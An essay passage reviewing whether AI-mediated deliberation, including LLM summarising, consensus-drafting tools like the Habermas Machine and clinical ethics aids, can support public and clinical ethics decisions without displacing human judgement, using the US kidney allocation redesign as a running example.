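# Can AI-mediated deliberation support public and clinical ethics decisions without displacing human judgement?

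## Deliberation, ethics committees and the jobs given to AI

In AI-mediated deliberation, people reason together towards a decision while an AI system summarises, drafts, advises or moderates between them. Since about 2023, researchers have tried it mainly on questions of public policy and mainly with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can read, summarise and write language. Some researchers also want AI to help with moral questions in hospitals, such as whether to go on treating a dying patient. The revision of the rules for sharing out donated kidneys in the United States, which people made before LLMs existed, involved both public policy and clinical ethics.

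*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) opens with this story. In its account, people in the early 2000s began to doubt that the rules were fair to older patients, urgent cases and different demographic groups. Public consultations and many rounds of feedback led to a new algorithm that weighed ten variables and won wide praise from doctors and patients. The one serious limitation, according to the paper, was that the process took 20 years.

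The official record gives a shorter time of eleven years. *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules, dates the start to 2003, when the network's board ordered a full review with public hearings. The new rules took effect on 4 December 2014, according to UNOS, the nonprofit that runs the matching system. The "ten variables" are probably the ten facts about the donor, including age, weight, diabetes and cause of death, that were used to score the quality of the kidney. The score sorted kidneys into four streams, and within each stream patients were ranked by other factors, chiefly how long they had waited and how hard their immune systems were to match. The score now uses eight variables, because two were removed in October 2024, according to *Race and Hepatitis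 C Status No Longer Included in Calculation*, a notice from HRSA, the responsible federal agency.

Under the old rules, a kidney went mainly to whoever had waited longest. OPTN complained that this often gave long-lasting kidneys to patients with few years to live, and shorter-lasting kidneys to patients with many. The first proposed replacement would have given each kidney to the person who would gain the most years of life from it. The committee ran more than 50 simulations of this and other designs. In *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, its chair, Friedewald (2013), compared five of them for the board and gave the forecasts below. "Age matching" favours patients within 15 years of the donor's age. "Longevity matching" offers the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of patients whom doctors expect to live longest after a transplant.

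| Design | Years of life gained | Kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Most years gained, with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| Most years gained | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (the design proposed) | 8,380 | 52% |

The medical knowledge behind these figures cannot determine which row to choose. David Robinson, who wrote a book about the redesign, says in the Russell Sage Foundation interview *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book* that whether to seek the greatest benefit or give everyone an equal chance is a moral choice, not a technical one. By his account, public meetings rejected seeking the greatest benefit as unfair because it would have shut out many older patients. It would also have disadvantaged Black Americans, whose kidneys fail three or four times as often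 as those of white Americans, partly because they have had worse access to care. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) adds the objection of a patient with polycystic kidney disease, who had kept failing kidneys working for years through healthy habits and would now move down the list because of age. According to OPTN's own record, a patient's priority would also have fluctuated from one offer to the next, and clinics feared that they could not keep everyone ready for surgery. Age matching then ran into problems with age discrimination law. The final design gave up about three quarters of the years of life projected in the top row.

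Robinson describes an allocation score used to choose between patients as a moral anaesthetic. It is easier to tell a patient that someone else had a higher score than that someone else's life came first. He doesn't think this is wholly bad, since somebody has to act and a number helps them do it.

The consultation changed the outcome, which is a good reason to want more like it, but it was slow and small. OPTN estimated in 2012 that hundreds of people had taken part over nine years. At the time, 92,696 people were waiting for a kidney. A further revision is under way. The committee asked the transplant community to rank its values in autumn 2021 and was still working on the weights in January 2025 (OPTN, 2025).

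### What deliberation is

The political scientist James Fishkin, in *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical*, defines deliberation as people weighing reasons together, under good conditions, to work out what should be done. Those conditions are reasonably good information and a balanced discussion with others who take part conscientiously. This definition excludes thinking alone, however carefully, and crowds shouting slogans.

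Voting counts what people want without recording why, and voters don't have to explain their choices. Deliberation often ends in a vote too, but participants first exchange reasons, which may change how they vote.

Polls count too, but they record opinion when most people have given the matter little thought. Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, describes a case from Japan that shows how far deliberation can change opinion. In 2011 the government was considering a switch from state pensions to individual investment funds. In a random sample of citizens, support for the switch fell from 69% before a weekend of discussion to 29% after it. Fishkin explains that participants had grasped who would carry the investment risk. He invented the method, so his explanation deserves some caution, but a fall of 40 points is large whatever the cause.

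Bargaining is harder to tell apart from deliberation, because bargainers also talk, sometimes for months. But bargainers give way because of what the other side offers or threatens, rather than because its argument is good. If two transplant regions each dropped an objection in return for a favour, they would have struck a bargain, even if neither thought the resulting rule right. Real processes mix bargaining and deliberation. Robinson describes the kidney rules as a compromise in which nobody got exactly what they wanted, and it would be surprising if argument alone had produced it.

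### Mini-publics and the trilemma

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and make recommendations. A citizens' assembly is one kind, and a Deliberative Poll, such as the Japanese weekend, is another. Fishkin explains how a Deliberative Poll runs. The organisers survey a random sample and invite its members to a meeting, typically over a weekend, for which they are paid expenses and a fee. A committee of people with competing views vets the briefing papers. Participants talk in groups of about fifteen, each with a trained moderator, and put their questions to rival experts and politicians. At the end they fill in the same confidential questionnaire as at the start. The moderators do not push for agreement, because groups that must reach a verdict tend to move towards extremes. Across the Deliberative Polls that Fishkin had run by 2011, answers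 to more than two thirds of the opinion questions changed significantly.

Governments often use mini-publics. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, tracked 716 deliberative processes in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023. Germany alone launched or completed 58 in 2025, according to a count by the University of Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie reported in *2025 review* (2026). Some take on clearly moral questions. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, one of the prominent deliberative processes the OECD lists, considered abortion before the country voted on it in a referendum.

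Fishkin's reason for not simply inviting everybody is what he calls the trilemma of democratic reform. He argues that, with familiar institutions, achieving any two of three worthwhile goals tends to prevent the third. The goals are deliberation, participation by most of the population, and political equality, meaning that each person's view carries the same weight.

The practical way to get both equality and deliberation is a mini-public, since a lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but nearly everyone is left out. If anyone can come and deliberate, the people who turn up will be those with time and strong feelings, and equality suffers. A national election combines participation and equality, but each voter has only one vote among millions and so has little reason to study the issues, and deliberation is lost.

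The kidney consultation did poorly on two of the three criteria. OPTN's list of participants at its 2009 forum in St. Louis consists of organisations: surgeons' societies, transplant coordinators and kidney patients' associations. They knew a lot about the subject, but they were not chosen by lottery, and most people on the waiting list never took part.

Fishkin believes that the problem has a solution, though an expensive one. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a Deliberation Day, a paid national holiday on which citizens would meet locally in gatherings of 500 and split into small groups to talk. This would require hundreds of thousands of moderators. By 2020 Fishkin was working with engineers at Stanford on an automated moderator for online groups, and had used it in a Deliberative Poll on solar energy in Tokyo. Tessler and colleagues have the same hope for LLMs,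 which can process far more contributions than any human moderator.

### Two kinds of ethics committee

A hospital cannot convene a citizens' assembly for a patient who may die this week, but one doctor tried something close to it. In 1960 Belding Scribner, at the University of Washington, found a way to keep people with kidney failure alive on dialysis for years, but he had only four machines. As Robinson tells it, Scribner believed that doctors were experts on medicine but had no monopoly on ethics. So he and the local medical society recruited lay people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to read anonymous files and choose who would be treated. The news caused an outcry. The committee had no clear rules, and reporters suggested that it favoured men with families to support. It closed, but it left behind the idea that doctors should not make such choices alone.

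Institutions now commonly have standing bodies for moral questions. One is the clinical ethics committee, which helps staff, patients and families with morally hard treatment decisions. Its members are typically doctors and nurses, often with a chaplain, a social worker, a lawyer or a trained ethicist, and sometimes a member of the public. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, give end-of-life care and futile treatment as typical subjects. They also note that the supply of these services varies between countries and that people dispute their quality. The committee usually gives advice, which the doctors and the patient, or whoever speaks for the patient, can decide not to follow.

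A research ethics committee has more power. It must approve a study on human participants before the study can start. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB), and federal rules require it to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits and checks what the researchers will tell people before asking for their consent. It can approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and the institution's officials may not overrule a rejection.

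An AI system that helps write a clinical ethics committee's opinion is therefore two steps from the decision, because the committee gives the opinion and the doctor and patient then decide. A system that helps a research ethics committee is only one step away, because that committee makes the decision itself.

### The jobs given to AI

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali review the projects that had tried to use LLMs for democratic purposes, most of them from the year or so after GPT-4 appeared in early 2023. They sort the projects into four groups by the job given to the LLM.

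Summarising is the most obvious job for AI, because a public consultation can produce more text than officials can read. In the Recursive Public project, which grew out of a Taiwanese scheme for online consultation, participants posted short statements about AI policy and voted on one another's. An LLM then summarised the main arguments and grouped similar ones, and a second tool laid them out as a map. The project produced a list of priorities.

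Aggregating means turning many views into one collective result. An aggregation rule, such as the rule for counting ranked ballots, traditionally works on a fixed list of options, but an LLM can write new options. In *Generative Social Choice*, a project by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 drafted statements that it predicted people would support more than the existing ones. On abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues discuss, also aggregates views by drafting many group statements and choosing among them in a simulated election.

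An LLM can also represent a particular person by predicting what they would say or want and responding in their place. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues trained LLMs to predict individuals' political preferences from survey data on Brazil's 2022 election, with the idea that the models might one day stand in for those people in a collective decision.

The fourth job is facilitating discussion as it happens. The Philippine news organisation Rappler built a chatroom in which an LLM questioned members of focus groups, asked follow-up questions and summarised their answers. The LLM then proposed policies, and the participants voted on them.

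Rappler's chatroom did at least two of the jobs at once, and the jobs are generally hard to separate. Lazar and Manuali point out that summarising involves selecting and merging views, and that a summary that reduces many views to a single output becomes a way of deciding.

A fifth job is giving ethical advice on hospital cases. The best-known attempt, METHAD, encodes principles of medical ethics in a form that a computer can process, and is not an LLM. A user enters the patient's condition and wishes as numbers, and METHAD returns a number between zero (against the proposed treatment) and one (in favour). It was a proof of concept. When Benzinger and colleagues searched the literature in September 2022, it was the only one of the five tools they listed that anyone had built. The other four were proposals, and most of those would do the proxy's job for individual patients, predicting what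 someone who can no longer speak would have wanted.

In both assemblies and hospitals, the question is whether these kinds of help leave moral judgement with the people responsible for it. AI displaces their judgement when its output settles a question they were supposed to judge, even if they formally approve the output.

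## Human judgement and what would count as displacing it

Judging a moral question means weighing the reasons for and against the possible answers and settling on one because of those reasons. An ethics decision involves more than this, because someone has to set the question, gather facts and views, weigh the reasons, decide, and afterwards answer for the decision. The kidney redesign went through all five steps, and an AI system could now help with any of them.

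| Step | In the kidney redesign | What an AI system could do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | The board orders a review of the rules | Choose which concerns reach the agenda |
| Gathering facts and views | The committee runs simulations and holds hearings | Summarise what people submitted |
| Weighing the reasons | The committee compares years of life gained with fairness to older patients | Score or rank the designs |
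| Deciding | The board adopts a design | Recommend one |
| Answering for the decision | OPTN explains the rules to patients who lose by them | Draft the explanation |

Researchers have proposed uses of AI for most of this sequence. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, McKinney identifies eleven possible uses of AI in a citizens' assembly, from helping with the agenda to writing consensus statements. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, place AI at every stage of online deliberation and note that real platforms often merge, reorder or repeat the stages. Ethics committees do this too, for instance when members start weighing a case and find they lack a fact.

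Help at an early step can determine the result of a later one. The policy scholar Bacchi (2024) argues in *Citizens assemblies and WPR* that the framing of the question always limits a citizens' assembly, and that its recommendations reflect those limits. If OPTN had asked only which kidney allocation design would gain the most years of life, the simulations alone would have settled the question, leaving the board nothing to weigh when it voted. The design that OPTN actually proposed would have lost.

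The same can happen when AI gathers views. If a summary of the hearings had left out the patients who objected to losing priority because of their age, the board could have carefully weighed everything it was given and still missed a reason. Public bodies increasingly use AI to write such summaries, but according to *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026), they have had no formal framework for checking the summaries against what people submitted.

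### Displacement on paper and in fact

Formal displacement means that the rules give the decision to a machine. A hospital would formally displace its staff's judgement if it let METHAD's number determine treatment. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (Salloch and Eriksen, 2024) quotes a suggestion by Meier and colleagues that machines may one day "replace human ethical decision-making in certain settings".

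Displacement in fact is harder to see, because people still approve the result without having judged it. An example is a court case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the details secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

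In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision wherever a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that calling the score merely preparatory would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, would escape the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

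The usual safeguard, which the bank had, is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve or can overrule the output. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the phrase's lack of a clear meaning as a recognised problem. An adequate safeguard needs to require more than a person's presence.

### Three tests

People pass the *power test* if the outcome would have changed had they judged differently. A clerk who cannot override a credit score fails it. The test has to apply to a committee as a whole, because a member outvoted eight to one may have judged carefully even though their vote did not change the outcome. The test's weakness is that people can have this power and never use it.

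The *alternatives test* is whether the people considered another answer seriously enough that they might have chosen it. It does not account for where the alternatives came from. If an AI system drafted a committee's three options, the committee may compare them closely without thinking of a fourth. The test is also too strict for easy cases, because nobody needs a rival option to reject a dangerous study with no scientific value.

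People pass the *reasons test* if they can give their own reasons and defend them against a question that the AI output did not cover. But they can also pass by inventing reasons for a conclusion they had already accepted, and an LLM makes this easier because it can supply the reasons along with the conclusion. Others fail unfairly, such as an experienced nurse who may see that a family is pressuring a patient before she can say how she knows.

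The timing of the reasons test also matters, because a committee that expects to be asked for its reasons is more likely to have thought the decision through. Salloch and Eriksen cite research on accountability in which people reasoned in a more balanced way when they knew they would have to give reasons but didn't know what kind.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a research ethics committee receives an AI recommendation on every study, may overrule any of them, and in two years overrules none. The committee passes the power test, because its refusal would have stopped any of the studies. But the absence of vetoes doesn't show whether the members checked each recommendation and agreed with it or stopped reading the files. To help find out, someone could pick a study at random and ask a member what else the committee considered and why it approved the study.

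A better check would vary the AI's recommendation while keeping the committee and the study the same. If the committee would approve the study when the AI recommends approval and reject it when the AI recommends rejection, the recommendation is determining the decision. Members may reasonably change their decision if a recommendation points to a real risk they had missed, but they should then be able to name that risk.

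In the second case, which involves no AI, the chair of a clinical ethics committee drafts every conclusion and the other members sign. If they sign without having thought about the patient, they fail the alternatives and reasons tests just as they would with a machine's draft. So anyone who objects to AI drafts only because the people signing didn't write them would also have to object to an ordinary way of running a committee.

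When members sign the chair's draft unread, they reduce the committee to one person, but that person has judged the case, belongs to the body that is supposed to judge it, and can explain the conclusion at the next meeting. If they sign a machine's draft unread, nobody has judged the case.

An AI system that only chooses which five of fifty concerns reach the agenda seems more modest than either, since it recommends nothing, but the members do not judge the other 45 concerns and may not know what they were. They can debate the five at length, consider alternatives, vote freely and give their own reasons, so their final decision still passes all the tests.

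Choosing the five is partly a moral decision. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes two ways of defining a representative selection. Proportionality gives each group places according to its size. Coverage selects concerns so that as many people as possible support at least one of them. Suppose that thirty of fifty participants share several concerns, and the rest form four groups of five with one concern each. Proportionality gives the thirty people three of the five places, so two of the small groups get nothing. Coverage gives every group one place. Neither result is a technical error, and the software has to produce one or the other.

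People don't always choose questions well. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve sessions of online Deliberative Polls in which moderators had picked a few of the participants' questions to put to experts. It used a standard called justified representation, under which any group of at least *n*/*k* people with similar interests deserves one question when *n* people share *k* questions. In a session with 56 participants and seven questions, for example, eight people were enough. A list fails if everyone in such a group would have preferred the same missing question to anything on the list.

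The moderators' lists missed the standard in six of the twelve sessions. GPT-4o's lists scored better on average than the moderators' in ten sessions, but their average score still missed the standard in three. De and colleagues estimated each participant's preferences by comparing the text of the listed questions with the question that participant had proposed. They did not ask participants whether they felt represented, so the result is good evidence about topics but weaker evidence about satisfaction.

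An LLM may therefore produce a fairer agenda than a human moderator. Whether it displaces anyone's judgement depends on who set the agenda before. Participants in these polls did not choose the final list, so an LLM would replace the moderator's judgement, not theirs. In a committee that normally sets its own agenda, the same software would replace some of the members' own judgement. Finding out how much requires applying the tests to the agenda itself: whether members can add a sixth concern, whether they looked at all fifty, and whether anyone can explain why the others were dropped.

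### Augmenting people's judgement

Enríquez and colleagues believe that AI can bring deliberation to far more people without making their choices for them. They propose four principles:

- AI should preserve agency and autonomy, which means informing people's choices without manipulating them.
- It should encourage mutual respect between people who disagree.
- It should promote equality and inclusiveness, so that everyone has the same opportunity to contribute and be heard.
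- It should augment active citizenship and not substitute for it.

In their view, an LLM can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep a discussion civil without reaching conclusions for anyone. They also think AI should make information easier to get, but should not cut short the slow work of understanding other people and changing one's mind for the sake of efficiency.

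Some experiments suggest that an LLM can help people deliberate without displacing their judgement. Enríquez and colleagues tested an LLM that asked people to spell out arguments for their own views and added no outside information. Participants took less extreme positions and felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. Argyle and colleagues found that rewordings suggested by an LLM improved conversations between political opponents without shifting their views on policy. Enríquez and colleagues accept that such results come from carefully designed settings and do not show that the tools work reliably elsewhere.

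They separate augmenting from substituting by distinguishing AI that *discovers* consensus from AI that *generates* it. A system discovers consensus when it finds a statement written by one participant that people on several sides support. If it writes the statement itself, it risks substituting for deliberation. This distinction is attractive because anyone can check who wrote a sentence, but their paper cites the work on the Habermas Machine as an example of AI identifying areas of agreement, even though that system writes the statements. Discovery also involves deciding which contributions mean the same thing and which ones to show people, much like the choice of five concerns from fifty.

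### Sharing the reasoning

Salloch and Eriksen ask what the person in the loop is supposed to be doing. They write about machine-learning aids for diagnosis and treatment, but the question also applies to software for ethics committees.

Salloch and Eriksen draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who builds on Kant. On this view, reasoning is something people do together, by making claims that others can challenge. Salloch and Eriksen argue that patients should be "fellow workers" who help interpret the machine's output, which they call co-reasoning. This goes further than asking patients for their preferences, because a patient may also know something relevant or spot a gap in the argument. For example, if a program predicts that a patient is likely to misuse opioids, the doctor should treat the patient's own account as evidence and not simply let the prediction override it. A patient without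 medical training can still ask why the doctor trusts the program, and the doctor then has to find a reason.

O'Neill also compares principles to equations, each of which narrows the possible answers until the person can see what to do. She rejects the idea that judgement consists of weighing principles on a common scale, because no such scale exists. Excellent work in obtaining a patient's consent, for example, does not make up for poor treatment. If she is right, a single score for or against treatment leaves out much of what judgement involves.

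The practical benefit of co-reasoning is still unproven. Clinicians sometimes follow a machine's advice over their own better judgement, and Salloch and Eriksen concede that making users more accountable has done little to correct this. They think a patient's questions would put a different kind of pressure on the doctor, but they cite no trial of the idea. They also admit that their account is deliberately vague about how hospitals should organise co-reasoning.

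In *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, Holm and Ploug (2024) also object that patients have no duty to reason jointly about their care, just as people leave their cars with a mechanic without discussing the gearbox. Patients should be able to ask for an explanation or contest a decision, but they don't have to. Holm and Ploug add that if dialogue improves reasoning, it does so whether or not a machine is involved, which fits the case of the chair who drafts everything.

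They are right that patients have no such duty, but the comparison with a mechanic works less well for ethics. The driver and the mechanic both want the car to run, whereas people in an ethics case often disagree about what the goal should be. Ethics committee members, unlike patients, have also accepted the job of reasoning about that goal.

Holm and Ploug also identify a flaw in Salloch and Eriksen's claim that an explanation succeeds if it establishes trust. A doctor could meet that standard by mentioning only the reassuring facts about a system. An explanation that supports judgement has to include the facts that might lead the patient to reject the advice.

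### Drawing the line by task or by use

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on systems whose tasks make them "high-risk", including some that assess people's claims to public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot escape these duties simply by requiring a human to be involved. Some limited tasks can qualify for an exemption, including narrow procedural tasks and tasks that prepare for an assessment, according to the list quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

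Even if choosing agenda items counts as preparatory, the European Commission would deny it the exemption if it contributes to outputs that materially influence how an official examines an individual case. Applying a rule based on tasks therefore still requires assessing influence.

The CJEU considered use from the start, so on its reasoning the same score can be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it and only information at a bank that does not. This comes closer to what displacement means, but it is hard for a hospital to apply when choosing software, because nobody can observe how a committee will use a system before it has one. The committee's habits may also change as members come to trust the system.

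The AI's task determines what people get the chance to judge, since even conscientious members cannot weigh 45 concerns that they never see. How people use the system determines whether they take that chance, which is why the unused veto is so hard to interpret. A developer can therefore promise only that a system leaves room for human judgement, not that a committee will exercise it.

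## Consensus written by a machine

People who use Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine write opinions, criticise drafts and vote, which gives them a good deal of room for judgement. But LLMs write all the group statements they vote on, which are meant to express what the members of a group can jointly accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, they interpret him as holding that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

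### How the machine works

About five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually a position and some reasons for it.

One LLM uses the members' opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A second LLM, a reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how strongly that member would agree with each candidate. The software turns these predictions into one ranking per member and uses the rankings in a simulated election, before any member has voted.

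The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidate statements two at a time. If more members rank X above Y than Y above X, X beats Y, and a statement that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no statement does, because X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The method then also counts chains of victories, each as strong as its narrowest victory. X finishes ahead of Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. The method also handles near-duplicate statements, which LLMs often produce. If each member named only one favourite, five wordings of a popular idea could split its supporters and let an unpopular idea win.

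The software repeats the whole procedure to produce several statements, which the participants rate and rank. The Schulze method picks a winner from their actual rankings, and each participant writes a private critique of it. The software uses the critiques, the opinions and the first winner to write revised statements, which the participants rank as before. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the winning revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

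Tessler and colleagues trained the writing model on statements that participants had rated highly and the reward model on participants' rankings, both from earlier rounds of the same exercise. In a later paper (2026), they report that the simulated election increased people's endorsement more than any other part of the system.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

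This lead is modest, and it is over beginners, not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected people's ratings, but the machine still led in endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 readers found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less influenced by the writer's own opinion. It found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

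This comparison left out the critique stage, which the researchers tested separately. Another 1,692 participants preferred the revised statement to the first version in about two thirds of their final choices. People may simply prefer whatever they have worked on longest, so the researchers asked 245 more participants to compare revisions that took their critiques into account with revisions that ignored them. Participants ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

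The researchers also checked whether people had changed their positions. Before and after the session, participants said how far they agreed with a fixed claim, such as "Taxes are too high". A group in which 80% agreed and 20% disagreed would score 60, the difference between the two. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three rounds of testing, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

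In a control experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator, and their groups stayed as divided as before. Mediation therefore seems to reduce division in a way that reading other people's views does not. It may not matter much whether the mediator is a machine, because positions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

The researchers measured the weight of minority opinions using software that places a text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly their share. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The researchers suggest that the first draft leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves somewhat towards the minority's view.

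The wording of the statements shifted towards the minority, but participants' opinions shifted, on balance, towards the majority. The majority side grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26%. The measure of wording also records only which side a text favours, so a statement can lean towards the minority and still leave out its best argument.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that runs such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They considered nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making asylum easier to get. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine cannot check facts, so it may produce a well-written statement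 of a group's false beliefs.

The Habermas Machine dates from 2024 and is built on Chinchilla, an LLM from 2022. Tessler and colleagues found that their specially trained version of Chinchilla did this job better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model that they had only given instructions. LLMs have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison needs repeating.

Researchers have since tested other ways to write and choose statements. The main examples are *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) and *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel to an earlier paper of the same name. Both used LLMs to estimate how satisfied people would be with the statements, so neither shows that real people prefer them.

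None of these experiments tested the machine on a large group. It writes a statement in seconds and could in theory take in hundreds of opinions, but it does not shorten the participants' own work. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people using AI mediators still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

### The rule for counting votes

The machine could use a different aggregation rule, and the choice of rule can determine the result. Suppose the reward model predicts that five members would give three statements the following scores out of ten.

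| | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Members 4 and 5 (each) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Total score | 29 | 32 | 27 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The same five members' opinions produce a different winner under each of three rules. Three of the five prefer A to both B and C, so the Schulze method picks A. Adding up the scores picks B. A rule that protects the least satisfied member picks C, because nobody scores it below 5.

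Each rule has a reasonable defence. A is the first choice of most members, though the other two reject it almost completely. B lowers each majority member's score by one point and raises each minority member's by three, which seems a good trade if a point means the same to everyone. C spares members 4 and 5 from a statement they dislike, but it would lose a majority vote against A or B. Choosing between these results is a moral decision, and the designer makes it before the participants write anything. In the kidney redesign, patients could at least see the rival designs and object to them.

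*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that every explicit aggregation tool enforces a particular account of representation. If someone asks a chatbot for a statement that five people can accept instead of using such a tool, the answer still favours some of them over others, and nobody can look up the rule behind it.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the aggregation rule a "transparent lever" and say that a designer could set it to amplify minorities. They had already tested other rules in a 2022 forerunner of the machine, which worked with predicted scores. Those rules ranged from the group's total satisfaction to that of its most dissenting member. Scores let people gain by exaggerating. If members 1 to 3 could lower their score for B from 8 to 6, B's total would fall to 26 and their favourite, A, would win. Exaggeration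 of this kind has no effect under the Schulze method, because it uses only the order of each member's preferences.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the social scientist Palomo Hernández describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the satisfaction of the group as a whole. Because the rule changed, this criticism fits the forerunner better than the 2024 system. In the example, a utilitarian rule would pick B, whereas the 2024 system would pick A.

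The result also depends on accurate predictions. If the reward model wrongly placed B above A for member 3, B would beat both rivals and win. The participants themselves vote later, but only on the statements that survive the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues removed exact repeats from the candidate statements but took no other steps to make them represent different views.

Blair and Larson think this gives the LLM too much control over the agenda, because voting on finished statements comes too late to affect what they contain. Their method applies a fairness rule while the text is being written. An LLM proposes possible next words, other models standing in for each member score them, and a search looks for the text with the highest score from its least satisfied member. On scenarios from the Habermas Machine research, the models estimated that this method served the least satisfied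 member better than the Habermas Machine did. The rule would favour C in the example, so a group would still need to decide whether it wants that rule.

### Several statements instead of one

A single statement may be the wrong goal on a question like abortion, where people hold opposing views they have thought about for years. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a way to produce a short list of statements, each representing a different part of the population.

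Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with each statement representing 20. The software looks for the statement and group of 20 people that leave the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the other 80.

Fish and colleagues proved that this method satisfies balanced justified representation, a stricter relative of the standard De and colleagues applied to lists of questions. If at least 20 people would all give some possible statement a high rating, whether or not anyone has written it, at least one of them must be matched with a statement that he or she rates that highly. This is weak protection for a group of 20, but it grows with the size of the group. In a like-minded group of 40, at least 21 people must be satisfied, because otherwise at least 20 dissatisfied members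 would remain, and the standard requires that at least one person in any such group be satisfied.

The proof assumes an LLM that predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement. Real LLMs do neither. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Given two different ratings, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. Boehmer and colleagues later proved a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the LLM makes more mistakes.

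The word "balanced" in their standard means that if nine people believe something and one believes the opposite, the majority's view gets nine tenths of the space. A list with one statement for each side would mention everybody but make the group look evenly split.

In the abortion trial, Fish and colleagues drew the five statements from the answers of 100 US residents and showed them to 100 others. Three statements were clearly for abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but also the view that it should be legal in cases of special hardship. That range would have been hard to convey in a single consensus statement.

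The trial found that 84% of people felt excellently or exceptionally represented, but the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. They also asked GPT-4o to write five statements directly, and 78% of people gave those the same high marks. Most of the success therefore came from having five statements and a capable LLM. The method's advantage was clearer for neglected groups. For each list, the researchers looked for groups of people who all gave the top mark to the same statement on the other list and a lower mark to the statement they had been matched with. The largest such group had five members for the researchers' own list and nine for GPT-4o's, both below the 20 needed for a valid complaint.

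For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose an extra check called "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the machine's, and the machine's list would be accepted only if none of the human statements revealed a group it had neglected. This would let participants propose alternatives to the machine's statements, which they could not do in the Habermas Machine experiments.

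### What endorsement proves

Suppose members of a clinical ethics committee disagree about whether to continue treating a patient who is on a ventilator and unlikely to recover. An AI system drafts a statement, and all of them endorse it.

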